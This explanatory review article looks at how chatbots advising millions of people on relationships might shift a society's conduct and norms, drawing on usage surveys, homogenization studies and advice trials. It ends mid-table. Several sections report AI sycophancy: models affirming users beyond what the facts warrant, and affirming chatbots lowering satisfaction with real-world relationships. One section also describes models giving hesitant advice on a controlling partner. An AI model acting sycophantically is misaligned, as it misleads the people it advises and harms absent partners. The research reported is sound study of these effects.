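# Population-scale effects of one AI system advising millions of people on their relationships

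## Who asks chatbots about relationships, and what counts as an effect on society

A chatbot is a program that answers written questions in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have asked chatbots about private troubles, with questions such as "Should I break up with him?" People have always asked someone that question, such as a sister, a priest or a colleague. Each of those advisers knew a few dozen people and had their own view of when a relationship is worth saving, so the advice given across a town varied about as much as its residents' views. A newspaper columnist reached far more readers, but answered only a handful of letters a week, in print, where anyone could object. A chatbot answers in private and fits its answer to the asker's details, as a friend would, but it also answers millions of other people. Whoever sets its answer policy, the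 rule for answering everyone who sends a similar question, is therefore advising a population.

Relationship advice here means an answer to a person asking what to do about a partner, possible partner, friend or relative. It may help or harm that person without changing society. An effect is population-scale if it changes the average or spread of some measure across a whole society, or the society's shared expectations, and not only the lives of the people who ask.

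### How many people ask

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the most carefully described count. The company's researchers randomly sampled a million conversations with Claude, its chatbot, from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. They used a classifier to find conversations in which people asked what they should do. About 6% qualified, and 12% of those concerned relationships, or roughly one in 140 of all the conversations kept. The count is strict because the researchers excluded requests for general information, put parenting in its own category, and filed conversations that touched several subjects under the most prominent one. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's users are not a representative sample of any population.

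*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults, who sent 18 billion messages a week. The paper classifies 1.9% of messages as "Relationships and Personal Reflection". Its sample excluded people under 18, people who were not logged in and conversations that users had deleted, and people probably delete embarrassing conversations more often than others. Some relationship questions were probably also classified under "Practical Guidance", a much bigger category that includes how-to advice of all kinds.

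In November 2026 the New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document provided by an employee. According to Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026), users ask for life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and almost half of those are about conflicts with other people. That is about 7% of all conversations, compared with 1.9% of messages a year and a half earlier.

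Part of the gap may arise because one figure counts conversations and the other counts messages. If someone sends forty messages about a coding problem and three about a quarrel with her boyfriend, half of her conversations but only 7% of her messages are about a relationship. The categories also differ, since "conflicts with other people" would include those with bosses and neighbours. Use has changed as well. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the shift away from work continued through December 2025. OpenAI has not published the document, so outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation contributes. The 15% figure also doesn't measure how many different people ask, or whether they act on what they read.

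These numbers allow a rough, illustrative estimate of how many relationship questions ChatGPT receives each week. Users sent it 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If the average conversation contains five user messages, which is a guess, that makes 3.6 billion conversations. If about 0.7% of them raise relationship questions, the rate Anthropic's strict count implies for Claude, the total is about 25 million a week. At 7%, it is about 250 million. These estimates cover only one company's product, and the usage data are more than a year old.

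Surveys count people instead of conversations, and their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, one in five of those aged 18 to 29 and roughly one in ten of those aged 30 to 49 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to News Anyway's *AI Chatbot Relationship Advice Is Reshaping Intimacy, Experts Warn* (2026). Both findings can be true if many young people have tried it but fewer do so regularly. In Britain, 43% of adults have asked a chatbot about something personal, according to Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), but Uswitch is a commercial comparison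 site, and the questions were most often about health, money or career.

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute survey of 2,002 adults, found that 38% of respondents trust chatbots at least somewhat on personal relationships. This figure is about trust, though it is easy to misread as a measure of use. Each respondent rated two of six topics, so only about a third of the sample rated this one. On the same topic, 90% trusted friends and family and 78% trusted experts.

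Among people who use chatbots at least weekly, 31% turn to them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, which includes talking through relationship problems. That is about a fifth of the whole sample. But the sample came from an online panel, and 93% of it had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of the public in an Ipsos study that Enock and Margetts cite. Ipsos's lower rate of weekly use (35%) implies that about a tenth of British adults use chatbots for this kind of support.

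### Where the advice comes from

Few people seem to tell a chatbot how to advise them. Three quarters of the weekly users Enock and Margetts surveyed don't even change the tone settings. Most people who ask for advice therefore probably get default advice, which is what a system gives without such instructions.

A chatbot's default advice has several sources. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which teaches it how people have written about jealousy, divorce and first dates. They then train it to give answers judged to be good, either by showing it examples or by rewarding it for answers that a second model scores highly. The second model has typically learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers also write instructions, some of which go to the model with every user's question (the system prompt) and some of which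 guide training. For example, Anthropic's staff wrote artificial relationship scenarios and had Claude produce two answers to each. A separate copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's "constitution", a document describing how Claude should behave.

A revision to any of this can change the answer to "Should I break up with him?" for every user of that model at about the same time. Individual answers will still vary, so an answer policy is a tendency that can be seen only across many answers. People rarely type the same sentence, and even when they do, they can get different phrasing and occasionally a different verdict, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words.

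Another reason "one system" is a simplification is that people use competing chatbots. The Associated Press (2026) interviewed a San Francisco woman who switches between ChatGPT and Claude for dating help, and reported that others use Grok or Gemini. However, Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that in April 2025 ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as either Claude or Microsoft's Copilot.

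Separate companies can also produce similar advisers. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models from American, Chinese and European developers and found that, on average, they affirmed askers' actions more often than human respondents did. This tendency is known as sycophancy when it goes further than the facts warrant. Such a shared tendency matters more for society than which company's model people use. More than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), so a single approach to answering reaches societies with quite different ideas about when a couple should separate.

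### The people outside the conversation

When someone asks a chatbot about a partner, the partner is a third party who is affected by the advice but absent from the conversation. The partner cannot correct the user's account and may never learn that the conversation took place. Some partners do find out. According to News Anyway, Lindsey Hall, a Texas writer, came across a ChatGPT conversation in which the man she was seeing had written that he was not proud of her. They broke up soon afterwards. Children, in-laws and the next partner can also be third parties. Any tally of benefits that includes only satisfied users omits all of these people.

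The counterfactual adviser is whoever or whatever the asker would have consulted without the AI. The effect of a chatbot's answer is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened after the alternative. Jake Clay, a New Yorker whom the Associated Press interviewed, used to get texts from friends asking him to decode messages from potential partners. He gets fewer now because his friends ask chatbots. Clay was their counterfactual adviser. If he would have told them the same thing, the advice is unchanged, but he and his friends have lost an occasion to talk.

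Other people would otherwise have asked nobody. A YouGov survey from July 2026, also reported by News Anyway, found that 13% of American adults and 23% of those under 30 had told a chatbot a secret or problem that they had told no human. Some of Claude's users say they came to it because they could not find or afford a professional. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, but its researchers say that transcripts cannot show whom people would have asked instead. This gap is serious because the same answer could be better than no advice but worse than the advice of a sensible relative.

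### Three ways a society can change

A shift is a movement of many people in the same direction. In an invented example, three women are unhappy with their boyfriends and would leave after 6, 12 and 18 months if they never consulted a chatbot. If a chatbot's advice leads each of them to leave three months sooner, they leave after 3, 9 and 15 months. The average falls from 12 months to 9, but the gaps between their leaving times stay the same.

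Suppose instead that the advice slows the hasty one and hurries the patient one, so that the three leave after 10, 12 and 14 months. The average is still 12 months, but the gap between the first and last to leave has shrunk from twelve months to four. Such a loss of variety, whether in advice, conduct or norms, is called homogenization, and a researcher who looked only at averages would miss it.

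The remaining kind of change is in norms. A norm is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think they should. Checking one's phone on waking is a habit, since people would do it whatever anyone else did. Sending a message after a first date is closer to a norm, because the other person expects it and will take silence as a refusal. Norms can change before behaviour does. The three women might leave after 6, 12 and 18 months just as before, while their friends come to see anyone who stays past a year as weak, so staying that long now risks their disapproval.

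Expectations about AI in dating are unsettled. One woman told the Associated Press that she would much rather get an AI-written farewell than have someone vanish without a word. Another said she would not reply to a man if she knew AI was writing his messages. If either view became the norm, people who had never shared it would also be held to it.

### From many conversations to a society

No known study has measured a change in a whole society's relationships and traced it to chatbot advice. Researchers have no otherwise similar society without chatbots to compare with, rates of marriage and separation move for many other reasons, and the conversations sit on company servers. Anyone who asserts a population-scale effect is therefore inferring it, through some or all of these links:

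1. Scale: enough people ask for their conduct to register in a whole society.
2. Influence: the answers change what people do, compared with what they would have done after hearing the counterfactual adviser. It is not enough that 75% of participants in a British trial said they had followed a chatbot's advice, as Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, report, because people can follow advice to do what they had already decided on.
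3. Uniformity: the answers lean the same way for people in similar situations.
4. Interaction: the conduct of people who took advice meets the conduct of others, some of whom took the same advice. Both halves of a couple may have asked, or a woman on a dating app may receive thirty opening lines from the same source.
5. Norm change: people notice the new conduct, come to expect it, and begin to hold one another to it.

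Only the first three are needed to shift the average. Suppose 20% of people in unhappy couples ask a chatbot, and the answers cause 5% of those askers to leave. Break-ups among unhappy couples then rise by one percentage point. If the answers also cause another 5% of askers to stay, the break-up rate does not change, even though the answers changed the outcome for 10% of askers.

A change in expectations depends much more on the last two links, and might need fewer people to ask chatbots at first, provided that what they do is easy for others to notice. If enough people start to end relationships with a long, considerate, well-organised message, a man who has never used a chatbot may find that his honest two-line message is now considered rude.

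## Does one adviser make advice and people more alike?

Advice, conduct and norms can each homogenize, or lose variety. Advice homogenizes when people in similar situations hear more similar recommendations, and conduct homogenizes when those people then act more alike. Norms homogenize when groups that used to expect different things of a wife, a grown-up son or a first date come to expect the same things. More similar advice doesn't necessarily make conduct more similar. If every adviser in a country answered "Do what your parents think best", the advice would be identical, but people's conduct would vary as much as their parents' opinions.

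For the three women in the earlier example, the gaps between their leaving times were enough to measure variety. But much advice is a verdict, and we can measure the variety of verdicts by the chance that two randomly chosen askers heard different ones. Suppose 100 people describe much the same unhappy relationship to 100 different friends, and 58 hear "leave" while 42 hear "stay". Another 100 ask a chatbot, and 42 hear "leave" while 58 hear "stay". The share who hear "leave" is 16 points lower with the chatbot, but the advice is no more alike, because the chance that two askers heard different verdicts is about 49% in both groups (2 × 0.58 × 0.42). If the chatbot told 95 of the 100 to stay, that chance would fall below 10%.

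Advice can share wording without recommending the same thing. A chatbot could tell one woman that leaving would honour her boundaries and another that staying to talk would honour hers. Most published measures detect similar vocabulary more easily than similar recommendations.

### Chatbots compared with a blunt forum

On the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice, strangers respond to accounts of relationship trouble and vote on one another's comments. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compares the highest-voted substantial comment on each of 11,565 posts from the forum with answers from four language models. The models received only the text of each post, with no instructions, so they gave their default advice.

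The main measure is a "leave ratio", the number of "leave" terms, such as "divorce" and "walk away", divided by the total number of "leave" and "stay" terms. "Stay" terms include "forgive" and "couples therapy". A ratio of 0.58 means that 58% of these terms were "leave" terms, not that 58% of comments recommended leaving.

| Adviser | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-consensus posts | Therapy terms per 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) |
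|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's top comments | 0.58 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 | 11.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 | 9.5 |

Reddit's commenters used about five phrases that authorize action ("you can leave") for every one that validates feelings ("that sounds really hard"), while in the models' answers the ratio was roughly one to four. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling and told her to start planning to leave. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

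Commenters mostly saved the vocabulary of therapy ("healing", "self-worth") for emotional subjects, while the models used it everywhere, even in a question about splitting the rent. Van Nuenen measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across topics divided by the average, which was 0.99 for the forum and 0.39 for the models. The coefficients differ partly because the models used about three times as many therapy terms, and dividing the same variation by a larger average gives a smaller coefficient. Judging by the overall averages, the standard deviations would be about 2.4 terms per 1,000 tokens for the forum and 2.9 for the models. So the models' use of therapy language probably did vary by topic, but there were no topics where they used almost none of it.

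The 153 high-consensus posts are those where at least 70% of the qualifying comments used leave language. Many involved controlling partners or infidelity. Averaged over the four models, the leave ratio rises from 0.30 on all posts to 0.46 on these, an increase of about half. The forum's ratio also rises by half. The models' answers responded to the seriousness of the situation but stayed at roughly half the forum's level. Van Nuenen notes that the gap between forum and models widens as the forum's agreement grows and concludes that the models cap directive advice however clear the case is, but the gap hardly changes in proportion.

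These results have several limitations. The models were small and cheap, and Van Nuenen acknowledges that larger models might behave differently. The word lists are crude, since "communicate" counts as a stay term even in "communicate that it's over", and "run" counts as a leave term. Two people who checked 50 pairs of answers almost always agreed with each other, though, about which was more directive or more therapeutic. The biggest limitation is the forum, where voters reward certainty and telling people to leave. Van Nuenen chose it for that reason, so that differences would show up clearly against an extreme.

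The study found that the models' advice differed greatly from Reddit's and had a common style across problems. It provides much less evidence that people with the same problem get the same verdict, and the models' leave ratios differed by a factor of two.

### The break-ups in the press

Press accounts seem to suggest the opposite. In Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me*, Lindsey Hall describes a conversation in which her boyfriend told ChatGPT his doubts about her over almost two months. She recalls it answering that he should consider ending the relationship (News Anyway also reported her story). A 21-year-old Canadian found that her long-distance boyfriend had been describing ordinary friction, such as her wish for more regular calls, as a sign that she was overwhelming him, and that his latest question was how to explain the break-up.

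Both kinds of evidence can be accurate. Editors look for dramatic cases, so couples who talked things over on ChatGPT's advice are less likely to be covered. The accounts come from the partner who was not in the conversation with the chatbot, and the Canadian's boyfriend told her that distance was the main reason. Van Nuenen's models also answered a single post, whereas Hall's boyfriend had supplied weeks of complaints. A system that tends to affirm its user will probably support what he is already inclined to do.

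Chatbots could suggest leaving less often than Reddit's commenters do but more often than a friend who knows both partners. No known study compares chatbots with friends on this, so it is unclear whether chatbots' default advice causes more break-ups or fewer.

### How alike the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best-known evidence on how similar language models' answers are. The study put 100 open-ended questions from real users to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. It converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, with identical texts scoring 1 and unrelated ones near 0. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from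 different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate how similar the answers are. Any two answers to one question share a topic, a language and a format, which raises their similarity score even when their ideas differ. When the researchers compared only answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20% to 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the answers do converge somewhat, but less than the original scores suggest.

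The comparison of time to a river appeared again in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 other models. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither team has a matched set of human answers, so it is still unclear whether models vary less than people do on these questions. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the most effective rewordings of the instructions, such as casting the model as a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. A company could make such a change for every user at once.

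In their review article *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) explain why models might converge. Predicting the next word favours common continuations over rare ones. The training text overrepresents English-speaking and well-off writers, and later training on people's preferences reduces variety further. They also describe a feedback loop in which people pick up a model's phrasing and use it in texts that influence others. They cite evidence that writing styles on Reddit and in scientific papers have already become less varied.

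It is uncertain how much of this applies to relationship advice. Most of the questions in the collection that Jiang and colleagues drew on involved creative writing, and the review's strongest evidence concerns style. The evidence on verdicts is mixed, so rival models are probably more alike in style than in the verdicts they reach. Cheng and colleagues found that rival companies' models share a tendency to affirm the asker, but van Nuenen cites an earlier study, written with P. S. Sachdeva, that found little agreement between models on everyday moral dilemmas.

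### Arranged marriages and ageing parents

A chatbot that serves every country could also erode differences between countries, even if people within each country still hear varied advice. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, adapts to an asker's society. Pourdavood took 55 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics and morals in about 90 countries, and rewrote each as a request for advice. For example, a question about whether homosexuality is justifiable became a parent's question about a son who had just come out. Pourdavood sent Claude each request without a country, then again with an opening sentence naming one of 12 countries. Another copy of Claude rated the position that each answer implied.

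Naming a country made almost no difference. The average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and in three quarters of the comparisons the rating did not change. Of the ratings that did change, 60% moved towards the named country's average. On gender and family questions, 80% of the answers gave clear, one-sided advice, and none deferred to the asker's culture or personal values.

Pourdavood also reports that when Claude answered the survey directly, 31 of 47 answers lay outside the range of every national average. One person's answers can also fall outside that range, because a national average reaches the end of a scale only if everybody gives the same extreme answer. A very tolerant Dane, for example, would fall outside it on many questions. A more serious limitation is that a single sentence naming a country is a weak cue, whereas real users may reveal much more about their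 lives.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that models adapt their answers to a user's stated country. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered ten dilemmas for users from ten countries. Two other models scored the answers from 1 (family and community first) to 5 (individual choice first). Stating a country moved all three models' answers towards family and community by roughly 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations.

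Even so, the answers were on average 0.76 points more individualist than local survey responses would predict. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. By topic, the gap was about 1.8 points for arranged marriage and 1.4 for unhappy marriages. Japan was the exception, since the models gave Japanese users more group-minded advice than local survey responses would predict.

The sizes of these gaps are not very reliable. The benchmark for arranged marriage is a survey question about divorce, and someone can accept divorce while wanting her parents to find her a husband. The effect of naming a country is more reliable, because it is measured by comparing answers with other answers. The two studies used different models, questions and scales, so it is hard to say why one found adaptation and the other did not. Both are consistent with chatbots that favour individual choice and adapt only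 partly, if at all.

That lean could reduce variety between countries while increasing it within the country it changes most. Suppose that 90% of young people in country A accept the match their parents propose, and only 10% do in country B. After some years of chatbot advice, 70% accept in A, and nothing changes in B. The gap between the countries has shrunk from 80 points to 60, but the chance that two randomly chosen young people in A made different choices has risen from 18% to 42%.

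Duties to parents raise a further problem because the same advice can have different consequences in different places. A daughter told she may put her career before caring for her father risks little where the state provides home care. Elsewhere, her sister may have to give up a job to care for him. An aunt would know about the sister, but a chatbot has that information only if the daughter mentions her, unprompted or in answer to a question.

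### Do the people converge?

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, looked for changes in people instead of in answers. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, one of them about taking a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers the current one. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of considerations. The chatbots had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything.

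People who had talked with a chatbot then gave more weight to personal interests, mainly achievement and power, relative to social ones such as tradition and care for others. They shifted by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the readers, depending on the chatbot. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI.

The researchers found little sign that this shift made people more alike. They measured how far each person's set of values lay from the group's average. Straight after the conversations, this spread had not changed reliably, but by the third dilemma it had narrowed by about a quarter relative to the readers. People became more alike in how strongly they put some values above others, but the researchers detected no convergence in which values came first. Participants borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations when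 they wrote advice, but their advice did not become detectably more alike.

The word "detectably" matters because, by the study's own figures, comparing one chatbot's users with the readers would reliably reveal only a change of about a quarter or more in the spread. A loss of a tenth could easily have gone unnoticed, which would matter in a society of millions.

Each chatbot gave different participants very similar replies on the same dilemma. The replies had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the participants' own messages. Some of that difference is probably because people type short, loose messages. Still, it suggests that people can receive nearly the same replies and remain different from one another.

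A nudge that fades within half an hour may still influence decisions, because people often consult a chatbot just before they decide something, when the nudge is strongest, and they can return to it before the next decision. Rahman and colleagues studied one conversation about a stranger's problem, so they could not see how repeated use affects someone's own choices.

### What might keep people different

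Personalisation is the most obvious way to keep advice from becoming more alike, since an adviser that remembers a user's children, debts and faith can fit its answers to them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot kept no information between sessions. For another, it received summaries of earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a profile from a long questionnaire. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. In the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take its advice.

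The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, did not measure whether personalised advice was more varied. Personalised advice is not necessarily more varied, since a chatbot might mention one user's twins and another's mortgage but still steer both towards talking things over.

Another result suggests that variety could also shrink because people become less willing to ask each other for advice. After five days, participants who used the ordinary chatbot or the one with memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot used the questionnaire showed no such drop for friends or experts. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial does not show whether chatbots caused the drop. If they did, people may be turning away from the advisers who differ most from one another.

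Competition between chatbots keeps advice varied to some extent. In van Nuenen's test, DeepSeek's leave ratio was twice Ministral's. On other measures the chatbots are close. Jeripity Venkata found that Claude and GPT-5.4 leaned towards individualism almost equally, although Gemini leaned about half as far. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, all three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction.

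One company's models can differ as well. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed about 310,000 conversations with three versions of Claude in 20 languages. Claude was warmest and most affirming in Hindi and Arabic, and it challenged people's assumptions most in English and Russian. These differences are evidence against complete sameness, but Anthropic did not plan them and does not know how many are desirable. They depend on the language someone writes in, which is a poor guide to whether they need comfort or criticism.

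Sycophancy may preserve differences of opinion better than any of these. If a chatbot tells a man who wants to leave that leaving is reasonable, and tells his equally unhappy neighbour, who wants to stay, that staying is reasonable, their opinions remain as far apart as before, and may move further apart as both men grow more confident. *Values in the Wild* (2025), an earlier Anthropic analysis of Claude's conversations, found that Claude mirrored users' values only some of the time. It expressed the same value as the user in 20% of the exchanges where it supported the user's values, and in about 1% of those where it strongly resisted them.

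Mirroring also exposes people to fewer views, a drawback that a measure of public opinion would not detect. Someone who used to ask three friends for advice might have heard three views. If she now asks a chatbot three times, she may hear only her own view, even though opinions across society are as varied as before.

### Why variety matters, and when it doesn't

John Stuart Mill made the classic defence of variety in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people differ too much in what makes them happy for one way of life to suit them all, and that societies discover better ways of living through "experiments of living". The first argument applies to relationship advice as well. Living apart for a year may save one marriage and end another, so an adviser who recommends it to everybody will fail many of them, even if it is the best single recommendation.

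Mill's other point is that unless some people try something unusual, nobody finds out when the usual advice is wrong. Suppose 1,000 couples face a similar difficulty, and 500 try a separation while 500 try counselling. Their friends can compare the results. If 990 try counselling and only ten separate, the comparison is about five times less precise. An even split is still only a rough guide, because people choose what they expect to suit them. Sourati and colleagues make a related argument about groups, citing research in which varied ways of thinking helped people solve problems together.

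Losing some kinds of variety, however, does no harm. The World Values Survey asks whether it is justifiable for parents to beat their children, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). According to Pourdavood, national averages run from 1.23 to 6.01, while Claude answered 1 every time. If chatbot advice moved every country towards 1, the world would become more uniform and children would be safer. Mill's argument allows for this, because he defended people's freedom to experiment with their own lives, not to harm others. Differences in how far people tolerate a violent husband are not worth preserving either. The worry about the models in van Nuenen's study is that they were uniformly hesitant about such violence, when uniformly firm advice to get somewhere safe might have been better.

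A loss of variety is worth regretting when each disappearing option suits somebody and the people it burdens have accepted those burdens. This is hard to judge from inside a conversation. One woman may want her parents to suggest husbands and know that she can refuse them all. Another may know that her family will throw her out if she refuses. Both could type "My parents have found someone for me. What should I do?" Advice to choose for herself might help the second woman but talk the first out of an arrangement she values. An adviser would have to find out whether the woman asking is free to refuse before recommending anything.

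## How good the advice is, and how far people follow it

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to invite his estranged brother to his wedding. He may like the answer, intend to follow it, do so, and end up better or worse off as a result. These are separate outcomes, though discussions of AI advice often treat evidence of one as evidence of another. He could like the answer and never send the invitation, or send it and regret it. What he does and what comes of it affect his family directly, while his opinion of the answer matters to society mainly because it influences whether he asks a chatbot again.

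*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some participants discussed personal matters with a chatbot that affirmed their views, and others with a neutral one. Those with the affirming chatbot found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to act on its advice, but they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

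### What raters can judge

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report two studies in which a total of 210 people who give advice at work judged chatbots' answers. In the first, 161 raters read posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Each post came with four unlabelled answers: the highest-voted comment, another well-rated comment, and answers from the OpenAI models GPT-4o and GPT-5. Raters scored the answers on qualities such as clarity and likely effectiveness, then ranked them.

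Raters ranked GPT-4o and GPT-5 clearly above both Reddit comments, and by a wider margin when they considered which advice would do the most good over several months. They often recognised the models' answers as AI-generated but still preferred them. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on most qualities, so a model that is better at other tasks is not necessarily a better adviser.

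In the second study, 49 raters compared edited answers. They most often preferred Reddit comments that a model had revised, although edited GPT-4o answers came first for long-term benefit. The revisions nearly tripled the comments' average length, from 113 words to 317. Some of the chatbots' lead in the first study may therefore have come from thoroughness and polish, which a model can add to a Reddit commenter's idea.

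Rankings like these have an advantage over askers' own opinions, because an answer that flatters the asker does not flatter the rater. The models' lead therefore probably does not depend entirely on telling people what they want to hear. But the raters judged how good the advice looked, and nobody checked whether it helped the people who had posted. The "experts" were teachers, human resources staff, coaches, counsellors and others recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The researchers acknowledge that these participants may not technically be experts.

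Ratings may also be less reliable for advice about relationships. Advice on getting up earlier mostly affects the person who asks for it. In a quarrel between spouses, the adviser and the rater would both see only one spouse's account, and the rater might give high marks to an answer that relied too heavily on it. The study compared chatbots with strangers on the internet, so it provides no evidence about how chatbots compare with a friend who has known the couple for years.

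### Do people do what the chatbot suggests?

Luettgau and colleagues, mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked people what they had done after receiving advice. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the British population. Each participant chose one topic from health, careers or relationships and answered questions about it, such as whether any relationship felt like a burden.

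The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups, and everyone talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a personal problem. These groups covered every combination of three conditions: whether the model had detailed safety instructions, whether it was told to give specific, practical advice, and whether it had personal information about the participant. The ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

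Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. By topic, the rate was 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers, and the relationship rate did not differ significantly from either of the others. All three are below 75.6%, probably because the researchers calculated them for a different set of participants.

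Personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two choices made no reliable difference. This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues, in which people were at first less willing to take advice from a personalised chatbot. But that trial measured willingness straight after each conversation, whereas the British researchers asked people weeks later what they had done. Willingness also rose over the trial's five days in every group, and fastest among people whose chatbot had their questionnaire answers. Personalisation may put people off at first but still make the advice easier to use.

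Most people in the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although they had only been chatting about something they enjoyed. Much of the 75.6% figure may therefore reflect how easy chatbots' suggestions are to carry out, or how readily people say "yes" when a researcher asks.

The 16-point difference between the groups does not measure the effect of the advice on conduct either, because the groups received advice about different things. A woman who reports following the chatbot's advice to ring her mother every Sunday may already have been doing so for years. To find out whether the advice changed anything, the researchers would also have needed to know how often similar people in the hobby group rang their mothers.

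Self-reports are also unreliable in other ways. Someone told to "communicate more openly" can count a single remark as following the advice. People may misremember a conversation from three weeks ago, or give the answer they think the researchers want. Participants who had intended to follow the advice were more likely to report doing so, as we would expect if many already agreed with the advice they received. But people more often followed advice that had surprised them, so they probably weren't all doing what they had already planned, though both findings are correlations.

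Luettgau and colleagues were particularly concerned that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, in more than 60% of cases. An AI model rated the stakes by how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the advised action was. But most participants raised fairly minor issues, and apparently only seven received advice in the highest-stakes band. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to advice to end a marriage.

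### Are they better off?

The British trial found no lasting benefit to well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Participants with a personalised chatbot did somewhat better than those with an ordinary one, but no better than the hobby group. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no sign that advice on personal problems made this more or less likely.

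People who followed the advice reported feeling better than people who did not. But the same was true in the hobby group, so perhaps people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The measure of well-being also combined 90 questionnaire items on subjects as broad as sleep, work and physical symptoms, so a conversation about a sister-in-law could settle a family row without changing the score much. The study did not measure how the other people in these relationships felt.

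A trial with a different control group gave a more encouraging result. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a break-up to either one session with a specially built chatbot or surveys alone. After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points with the chatbot and 3.7 points without it. After about a month, the chatbot's advantage had narrowed from 5.6 points to 2.6.

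The control group had no conversation, so the benefit could have come from the chatbot's method or simply from talking about the break-up. The British trial had a stricter comparison, because its hobby group also spent 20 minutes talking to a chatbot. The chatbots also differed. Menzel and colleagues designed theirs to challenge beliefs such as "I'm not good enough", because they expected an ordinary model to agree with its users too readily. A third of their participants missed the one-week follow-up. Their trial suggests that a chatbot can help with a specific kind of distress, but it provides little evidence about the advice chatbots give by default.

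### When the choice involves real money

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) observed a decision instead of relying on self-reports. About 150 of the 572 participants acted as advisers. The other 423 entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some had no advice.

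| | Chatbot | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
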